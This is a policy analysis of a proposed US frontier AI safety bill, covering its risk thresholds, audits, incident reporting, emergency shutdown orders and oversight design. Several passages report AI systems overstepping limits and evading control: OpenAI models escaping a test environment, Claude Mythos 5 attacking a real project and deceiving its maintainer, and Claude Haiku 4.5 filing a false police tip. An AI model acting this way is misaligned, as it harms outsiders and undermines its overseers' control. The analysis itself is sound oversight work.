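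If the Under Secretary can only raise the computing threshold, small developers know that a future official cannot bring them into the system. But the spending conditions already protect them from the expensive duties. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as far as 10²⁵, the EU's figure, and require a new statute to go lower. The EU also lets the European Commission designate a model below its threshold if the model is as capable as those above it.

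### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk has a size test and a cause test. For size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. For cause, the model must contribute materially by doing at least one of the following:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
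- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to run 300 extortion schemes that each cost a business $5 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no incident would come near the limit. The June draft had no such restriction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws do have one, so the July bill moved toward them. A drafter could instead treat related acts by the same model or the same attacker as one incident, as insurance policies often do.

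The bill is less clear about public information. It excludes harm from information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. But the weapons clause covers only help that "is not publicly available," and a rival's chatbot is available to the public, so the developer could make the same excuse under that clause. Repeating the exception for AI models in the weapons clause would solve this.

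### Reports, frameworks and audits

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. The report includes details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. However, developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework. A research lab in that tier could release its model with a report that gives the release date and supported languages but omits catastrophic risk, because the lab had never assessed it.

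Using a model in-house does not count as releasing it, so the lab could also run the model privately for a year without publishing anything, though it would still have to report serious incidents. Requiring every frontier developer to assess catastrophic risk before release or extensive internal use would close both gaps at modest cost, since the bill could require audits only for the larger tiers.

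A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, secures the model weights (the trained parameters needed to copy a model) and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. If the developer significantly changes the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

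Because the company must follow its own framework, a vague one is safer for it. A promise to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. To address this, the bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. How much the frameworks achieve will depend heavily on those rules, which could, for instance, require each developer to name the tests it uses and the result at which it would delay a release.

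Each year a large developer must also hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. If a framework promised three tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and the developer ran two, the auditor should report the missing test. But a developer that promised only one weak test and ran it would pass the audit.

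The IVO would address that weakness for very large developers by judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would cover risks from internal use as well as from releases. At least every six months, it must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

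A negative opinion from the IVO would not by itself stop a release. The developer must hire the IVO, give it access and answer its recommendations in writing, but no provision clearly requires the developer to reach the acceptable level of safety. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory, and a separate emergency power covers imminent catastrophes. Congress could add one sentence requiring very large developers to meet that standard, but it should first examine closely what the standard allows.

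### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as the benchmark for IVO assessments. A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model passes when

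B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass at 3%, and would not fail until the chance reached 4%.

The loss can include lives, but the bill gives no method for valuing them. US transport regulators value each death prevented at about $13 million. At that value, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, and a 1% chance of that loss would have an expected cost of $13 billion. A model with that risk would pass, although the expected number of deaths would be 1,000.

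The people who gain from the model may also not be the people at risk. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay at most a tenth of the $500 billion loss, even if a court held it responsible for all of it. Its own expected loss is at most $500 million, so an expected profit of $8 billion would make the gamble very attractive to its shareholders. Victims, insurers and taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss, and the standard does not require that they receive any of the benefit.

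The estimates are also very uncertain. Under the bill, the IVO would judge whether the developer meets the standard, using methods the Under Secretary approves when licensing the IVO, but most of the information would come from the developer. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, and two competent evaluators could easily differ by a factor of five. If the true probability were 5% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the model would fail.

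The benefit depends on what the model is compared with. If existing models already provide $18 billion of the $20 billion, releasing the new one adds only $2 billion, which is less than its expected loss. The bill does not specify whether to count the total benefit or only the added benefit, and developers would prefer the total.

Judging each model separately also hides the combined risk. If companies released ten models a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years would be about 39%, even though every model could have passed its own assessment.

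Even with perfect estimates, the standard would let a developer skip worthwhile safeguards. Suppose the company could spend $1 billion to cut the probability from 1% to 0.1%. This would reduce society's expected loss by $4.5 billion, from $5 billion to $500 million. The standard would not require this spending, because the model already passes. Ordinary negligence law is stricter. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it prevents.

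There is a reasonable case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model, including one that might speed up work on cancer drugs. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines with fatal side effects because they save more people than they kill. But patients usually take a drug's risk for their own benefit and can refuse it, while a person killed by an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped design it.

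Congress could write the standard in several other ways, and they give different answers in the invented case.

| Standard | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits exceed expected loss (the bill) | $20 billion against $5 billion | Passes |
| Added benefits exceed expected loss | $2 billion against $5 billion | Fails |
| Developer adopts every safeguard worth its cost | $1 billion would avoid $4.5 billion | Fails until the developer adds the safeguard |
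| Chance of catastrophe stays below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 is 100 times too high | Fails |

A fixed limit on risk would protect the public best if evaluators could measure that risk. US nuclear regulators use a similar benchmark, a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that chance by studying pumps and valves that have failed many times before. But a claim that a new AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster would be mostly guesswork, and a developer under pressure could find an evaluator willing to make it.

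The requirement to adopt worthwhile safeguards is easier to apply because it depends on comparisons. An evaluator may not know whether the risk is 1% or 3%, but may know that a particular access control removes most of it. But if no affordable safeguard exists, a developer could release an extremely dangerous model under this standard.

The most practical replacement would combine the two. It could require a developer to adopt every safeguard unless the cost is clearly out of proportion to the risk it removes, and prohibit release if the remaining risk is above a ceiling set by the Under Secretary. The IVO should have to report a range for the remaining risk and compare the upper end with the ceiling. A developer would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, since a narrower range could get its model approved.

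### The state laws and the June draft

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted frontier safety laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, define catastrophic risk much as the federal bills do, and require published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. They differ mainly on outside checks and company size.

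| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tier | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Similar to California | Revenue above $500 million | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers | Licensed IVO, every six months | Annual audit; IVO as well for very large developers |
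| Ownership filings | None | Required for large developers | Required for large developers | None | Required for large developers |

A company that follows all three state laws would already have most of the documents required by the July bill. Its new obligations would be to meet federal minimum requirements for the framework and, if it is very large, to have an IVO judge whether its safeguards are adequate. These additions matter because disclosure laws largely let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Under such a law, a developer could comply by publishing and following a framework that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe.

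The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. An unreasonable-risk standard is vague, but it would let a court ask whether the developer ignored an obvious precaution, which the FRONTIER Act's standard does not.

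The June draft combined the compliance check and the adequacy check in one IVO review. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, of the three laws, only the Illinois law had a comparable audit requirement, and that it did not create a system for licensing the auditors. The July bill splits the checks, which lets ordinary audit firms do some of the work. But it also means a large developer just below the top tier never has to show anyone that its framework is adequate.

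If the federal bill passed, it would preempt state rules on these subjects, and the state laws would lose much of their force. The comparison therefore matters most where a state currently gives more protection than the bill would, as with whistleblowers.

### How outside evaluation works now

Some of the largest developers have begun giving outsiders much closer access without a federal law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

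OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These agreements suggest that close access is workable, because two leading companies have let outsiders into their organizations. But they differ from bank examinations in that a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination, while an AI company can decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report.

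The July bill would give IVOs firmer rights. A very large developer must provide the unredacted records, staff and systems that an IVO reasonably needs, and the IVO must disclose any important limits on its access. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, redacted only as far as reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the unredacted report, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

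The rules for annual compliance audits are weaker. A developer may redact to protect the same kinds of information, without the "reasonably necessary" limit or the review process. The audit provision also gives the Attorney General access only to a redacted report. Congress could apply the IVO rules to audits as well. It should also require a developer to publish a corrected version when the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper, because the bill provides for that finding but does not specify what happens next.

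### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the July bill, a very large developer chooses and pays its own IVO. Only a handful of companies would need one. An IVO with two clients, each paying $30 million a year, could lose half its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and an IVO could lose its license for failing to report serious deficiencies. But these safeguards work best after a failure has become visible, and that failure might be a catastrophe.

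The bill also protects an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. No auditor could afford to insure against a $500 billion claim, so some limit on liability is probably necessary. But this protection weakens the case made by Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he praised a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." Under the bill, the main risk an IVO faces is losing its license. Congress could keep the limit on catastrophic claims but allow fines for careless work before any harm occurs.

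Having someone else assign the auditor would deal with the conflict more directly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

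The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about catastrophic risk. The experiment still supports having developers pay into a fund from which the Under Secretary assigns and pays IVOs. However, an administration could assign a friendly evaluator to a favored company or a hostile one to a critic. Selecting randomly among qualified IVOs, for a fixed term of several years, would reduce that risk.

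All of this depends on having enough qualified IVOs. The current market is so small that both companies' arrangements include METR. Because the bill would require every IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether existing work with developers disqualifies METR and similar groups, which have much of the relevant expertise. If it does, few capable applicants may remain.

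The bill makes some allowance for this by delaying the IVO duty until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first license came six months later, developers would have until about mid-2029 to hire an IVO. If no organization qualified, the duty would never start. But licensing a single IVO with room for only one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer.

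A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity to assess every covered company. If that capacity didn't exist by a fixed date, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would start doing the assessments itself. CAISI would need money and staff to do this. The bill instead orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on the size and independence of the IVO market. Those reports would show any shortage of IVOs but do little to fix it.

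### Protecting whistleblowers

Auditors depend heavily on what a company's staff tell them. The June draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. The July bill dropped that protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

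The bill would give employees one limited way to raise safety concerns, a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control. If an engineer discovers that her company skipped a biological weapons test promised in its framework, there may be no incident to report, because no one has stolen the weights or lost control of the model. If she tells the Under Secretary anyway and the company fires her, the bill would give her no remedy.

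According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers and also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and provide a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

The sponsors may have dropped the whistleblower protection to keep the bill simple. Trahan's office describes the July text as the Commerce-related part of the June draft, and the Labor Department usually handles retaliation complaints, so restoring the provision could bring in another House committee. But the wording already exists in the June draft and in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025. Congress should extend the protection to contractors and to anyone who speaks to an auditor or IVO. It should also cover good-faith reports of a serious danger that breaks no rule, since a developer can comply fully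 with a weak framework while its own engineers believe the model is unsafe.

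## Reporting incidents and stopping a dangerous model

A model can do something dangerous between scheduled audits and IVO assessments. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require developers to report serious incidents within days and allow the Secretary of Commerce to order a developer to stop building, releasing or using a model. Trahan's November revisions would widen the reporting duty and add a milder order for problems that are not emergencies.

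### What developers must report

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of the model
- the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

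*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm. California's SB 53 is much narrower, because it counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Under that wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt.

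Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. New York's RAISE Act also uses 72 hours, according to CSIS. The June draft allowed 15 days, which is California's usual deadline according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, which is useful because three days after a break-in a company often doesn't know how the intruder got in.

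If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Because of a drafting mistake, the 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour paragraph, so a developer could argue that notifying law enforcement replaces that report. The Under Secretary might then never hear about the most dangerous incidents. Changing the wording to "in addition to" would fix this.

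Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summary would be due every three months unless the developer and the Under Secretary agreed on another reasonable schedule.

The November revisions extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. The second change removes an incentive to avoid keeping records. Under the July text, the reporting period starts when the developer learns the facts, so a company that keeps no record of what its agents do online may never have to report anything. But the law needs a standard for when a developer should have known. Congress could require large developers to log their agents' actions on outside systems and review the logs within, say, seven days, and start the reporting period when the review deadline passes.

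Reports of near misses have proved useful in aviation. Pilots have filed them with a confidential NASA system since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations. But an AI developer could have far more to report than an airline. If its agents run 10 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 includes an attempt to get around a restriction, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day. A workable rule would require individual reports only when a model defeats a safeguard or reaches an outside system, and quarterly totals for other attempts.

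### Three incidents from 2026

None of these definitions has ever been law, but three incidents from July 2026 give them a fair test.

| Incident | July bill | November revisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escape a testing environment | Report due | Report due |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project during a UK government test | Probably due, depending on the meaning of "loss of control" | Due, at least as a near miss |
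| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Due only if Haiku 4.5 is a frontier model | Same condition, but the clock could start earlier |

OpenAI's case is the easiest. The company disclosed a cyber incident it called "unprecedented", in which two of its most advanced models escaped a testing environment and reached systems outside it, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). This was clearly a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, even if the models did no damage. The 24-hour rule would apply only if the escape endangered someone's life, for instance by disrupting a hospital. The July bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the owners of the systems its models reached.

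In the second, harder case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found no resulting harm, so the harm clause doesn't apply. The deception clause doesn't apply either, because it covers only deception of the developer, and Mythos 5 deceived an outsider.

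That leaves loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. Anthropic could argue that nobody lost control, since the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. But an attack on an unrelated person's project goes well beyond running a test with fewer safeguards. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. The better reading is that a report was due. Congress could settle this by defining loss of control to include any significant action a model takes on an outside system without its operator's authorization, even if the operator could have stopped it.

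The reporting duty would fall on Anthropic, because the institute didn't develop the model. Anthropic's 72 hours would start only when it learned enough about the attack. If an outside tester waited three months to tell the developer, nobody would have missed a deadline. Congress can't easily bind a British agency, but it could require American developers to include a 48-hour notice clause in their testing agreements.

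In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

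Anthropic is a frontier developer, but it must report only incidents involving its frontier models. Haiku is its line of smaller models, and Anthropic has not published how much computation it used to train this one. If it used less than 10²⁶ operations, no report was due. If it used more, a false tip could count as a loss of control, because that clause sets no minimum size. Under the November standard, it would then matter whether Anthropic should have noticed in July.

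A false tip is much less serious than mass casualties, and a law that treated it like stolen weights would waste everyone's time. It is still worth recording, because a developer may run its small and large models with much the same agent software and monitoring. Quarterly totals could cover all of a frontier developer's models, whatever their size. The law should also require the developer to promptly tell the affected organization, in this case the police department, which had more use for a warning than the Commerce Department did.

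### Correction orders

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer and can require an extra assessment of a very large developer. But the developer has no clear duty to make the fixes an evaluator recommends. The next step up is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would be hard to justify for the Mythos 5 test and absurd for the police tip.

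The correction orders in the November revisions would fill much of this gap, because the government could tell a developer to fix a problem without shutting down the model. After the Mythos 5 test, for example, an order might have required Anthropic to keep the model off the live internet until the company had shown that its safeguards could block such attacks. Such an order burdens the developer much less than a shutdown, so the law can reasonably require less proof from the government. The statute should still make the government identify the deficiency, set a deadline and give the developer a hearing. Otherwise, an official could use repeated correction orders to redesign a model.

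### How an emergency order works

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. For example, an order could leave a chatbot running for ordinary customers but block it from answering biology questions. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can act even if the Under Secretary objects.

The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for it. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

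For a final order, the Secretary must also make a written finding that gives its factual basis and reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must apply them. The Secretary can issue the order only after the developer has had its hearing or missed the deadline for requesting one. The example below gives the dates for an order that a developer receives on June 1 and contests on the last day allowed.

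| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| June 4 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| June 11 | The developer requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| July 11 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| July 15 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can now sue |
| July 16 | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
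| October 13 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than proof that something is more likely than not. The Secretary may pick the hearing officer.

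The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift an order within 14 days.

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review a final order, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge would ask whether the Secretary acted lawfully and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. The judge could not overturn the order just because they would have decided differently.

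The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect. In the example, if the hearing decision slipped from July 11 to July 17, the provisional order would already have lapsed. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, so a six-day delay could put a dangerous model back in use. Letting a judge extend a provisional order by up to two weeks would prevent this.

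The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A model with a small but material chance of causing mass harm in five years presents that risk today, so it would meet the definition. If Congress wants an emergency power, it should require the harm to be close, not just the risk. The test could be whether a catastrophe is substantially likely to happen before a correction order could prevent it.

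Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill it gave lawmakers. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on a scale similar to the FRONTIER Act's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits help with nuclear or chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. Anthropic would be subject to the power, so it has an interest in keeping it narrow.

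### Political misuse

The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and an administration could use an emergency order to punish a company it dislikes. A 45-day suspension would cost a company about $3.1 billion if the suspended model earned it $25 billion a year. The threat of an order alone might make the company drop a lawsuit or change how its chatbot answers political questions.

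The July bill gives the company little help during those 45 days, because no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to retaliate against a critic. By comparison, a federal judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side must normally limit it to 14 days, with one possible extension of the same length.

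Some form of emergency power is still worth having, because a court case can take months and a model could help someone release a pathogen in the meantime. But review should be faster, and Congress could let the developer go to court within days of a provisional order while keeping the order in force until the judge rules. It could also require the Under Secretary's staff to put their technical opinion in the record, so that the judge would know if the Secretary had overruled them.

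Section 8 of the bill would also restrain an administration, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit could matter already, since the Trump administration in effect requires approval before developers release advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Written findings and deadlines would give a company more protection than an informal demand from the White House. However, an official could avoid the limit by citing another reason for restricting a model, such as export controls.

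### Stopping a model before release

An order to stop a model may come too late if the model has already been released. The July bill allows a developer to publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so Commerce could learn about the model at the same time as the public. If the developer's IVO then found an imminent danger, the IVO would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The emergency power also covers development and internal use, but the Secretary can't stop an unreleased model without knowing that it is dangerous.

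Several other proposals try to act earlier.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | What it requires beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk | Frameworks, reports and, for very large developers, an IVO |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Order to slow, suspend or shut down a model | A working way to do each of these |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Emergency order; power to block release | Government testing against federal standards |
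| MONITOR Act (December) | No release without approval | A license for each advanced model |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Power to block release | A duty of care |

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also require developers to report incidents and, most usefully, to build the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act assumes that a developer can obey an emergency order. Developers should test this in drills, because a developer with thousands of agents running on rented machines in several countries may not be able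 to comply.

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar shutdown requirement in September. A drafter could add one to the FRONTIER Act without moving the power to Homeland Security. If both House bills passed unchanged, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would leave orders from Homeland Security open to challenge.

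The SAFE AI Act became much stronger between its outline and its discussion draft. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline on November 19, in which they promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their discussion draft, released on December 2, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, as Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

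The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An emergency order could pause such research too, but only after the Secretary identified a particular model as an imminent danger. By then, the people who had to explain the danger might not understand the research.

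The draft's main weakness is delay. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that releases a new model every four months could release four before the standards applied.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. Developers would bear the burden of delay, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves the public at risk while the government gathers evidence. But a licensing office with too few experts would either hold up safe models for months or approve dangerous ones without examining them closely. Licensing would also give an administration another way to punish a company, since refusing to decide on a license is easier than defending a written emergency order.

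The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. The duty requires developers to take reasonable precautions, so the government could object when an obvious safeguard was missing without proving that a catastrophe was close. But developers can't be sure in advance what counts as reasonable, and the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has already divided the House and Senate. Pairing the duty with published federal standards would help, because a developer that met them could presume it had complied unless it knew of a danger the standards didn't cover.

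A September coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for binding standards set by the government instead of by companies. The revised FRONTIER Act still has no such standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. A reasonable middle course would be to require very large developers to give 30 days' notice before releasing a substantially new model. CAISI could test the model during that time, and the developer could then release it unless the government issued an order blocking it. This would need fewer staff than licensing and would let the government use its emergency power in time to prevent a release.

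### Open weights

Timing matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a developer runs a model only on its own servers, an emergency order can cut off every user within minutes. If the developer has published the weights, the order can do little more than make it take down the official copy. Suppose 100,000 people download a model in its first week and 99.9% of them later delete it. A hundred copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more.

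Under the July bill, an order automatically covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them. Extending the order to every holder would be hard to enforce in the United States and nearly impossible abroad.

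A power that works only after release is therefore close to useless for open weights. The notice period for these models should be longer, perhaps 60 days, and developers should have to test how they behave without safeguards, because someone will remove them. Supporters of open models can fairly object that a delay hurts researchers and small companies who can't afford to train their own. Limiting the rule to models above the 10²⁶ threshold would exempt most of the models those users rely on. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers during the waiting period, giving outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw it.

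### Secret reports

The FRONTIER Act would let an incident like OpenAI's stay largely confidential, even though a supporter said when its sponsors introduced it in July that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Lori Trahan. The developer would report to the Under Secretary in confidence, and only staff who needed the information could see the report. State attorneys general could also ask to receive reports. Congress and the president would get one report a year with anonymized totals, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

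Emergency orders could also stay secret for a while, because the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. A model could be unavailable for 45 days without any official explanation, and the public would not know whether the cause was a bioweapons risk or a political dispute.

It makes sense to keep some details confidential, because a full account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, and engineers may write more honestly if their words won't be made public. But in its letter, the coalition complained that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models. Annual totals would do little about that, even if Congress released them, because other developers couldn't learn from a count how to prevent similar incidents.

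The aviation system handles this better because NASA removes identifying details from pilots' reports and publishes them so other pilots can learn from them. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to identify a company even if its name is removed, and for serious incidents anonymity probably shouldn't be the aim. The Under Secretary could publish a short notice within 30 days to name the developer, describe in general terms what happened and state whether the problem has a fix. Technical details would go only to other developers and evaluators who need them. Near misses could stay anonymous, which would give companies less reason to hide them.

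The July bill also doesn't make clear how much of an incident report would stay secret. It exempts IVO assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, but doesn't exempt incident reports. Commerce would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and a court might not accept them for every part of a report. Because of that uncertainty, developers that can't predict what will become public will have their lawyers write the reports.

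## Writing the rules on algorithmic discrimination

None of the FRONTIER Act's duties would help the 58-year-old woman whom the supermarket's hiring software rejected. She has to rely on civil rights laws that Congress wrote with human decision-makers in mind. A discrimination title must specify how large a gap between groups' results is legal and who must check for it, since a rejected applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else.

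Two Democratic bills contain the most complete proposed federal rules on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, which had the most far-reaching state law, replaced it in May 2026 with a much narrower one.

### How neutral software discriminates

Software can discriminate without any data on race, sex or age, and without anyone intending it. One cause is the training data. If store managers spent ten years preferring younger cashiers, a model trained on their choices will learn to prefer résumés that look like those of the people they hired. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it had learned from a decade of mostly male résumés to mark down any that contained the word "women's."

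Deleting the protected trait rarely fixes this, because other data are correlated with it. Graduation year predicts a person's age almost exactly. ZIP code is a strong predictor of race in a segregated city, and long gaps in employment are more common among women. A model with thousands of inputs can also combine weak clues that no human reviewer would notice.

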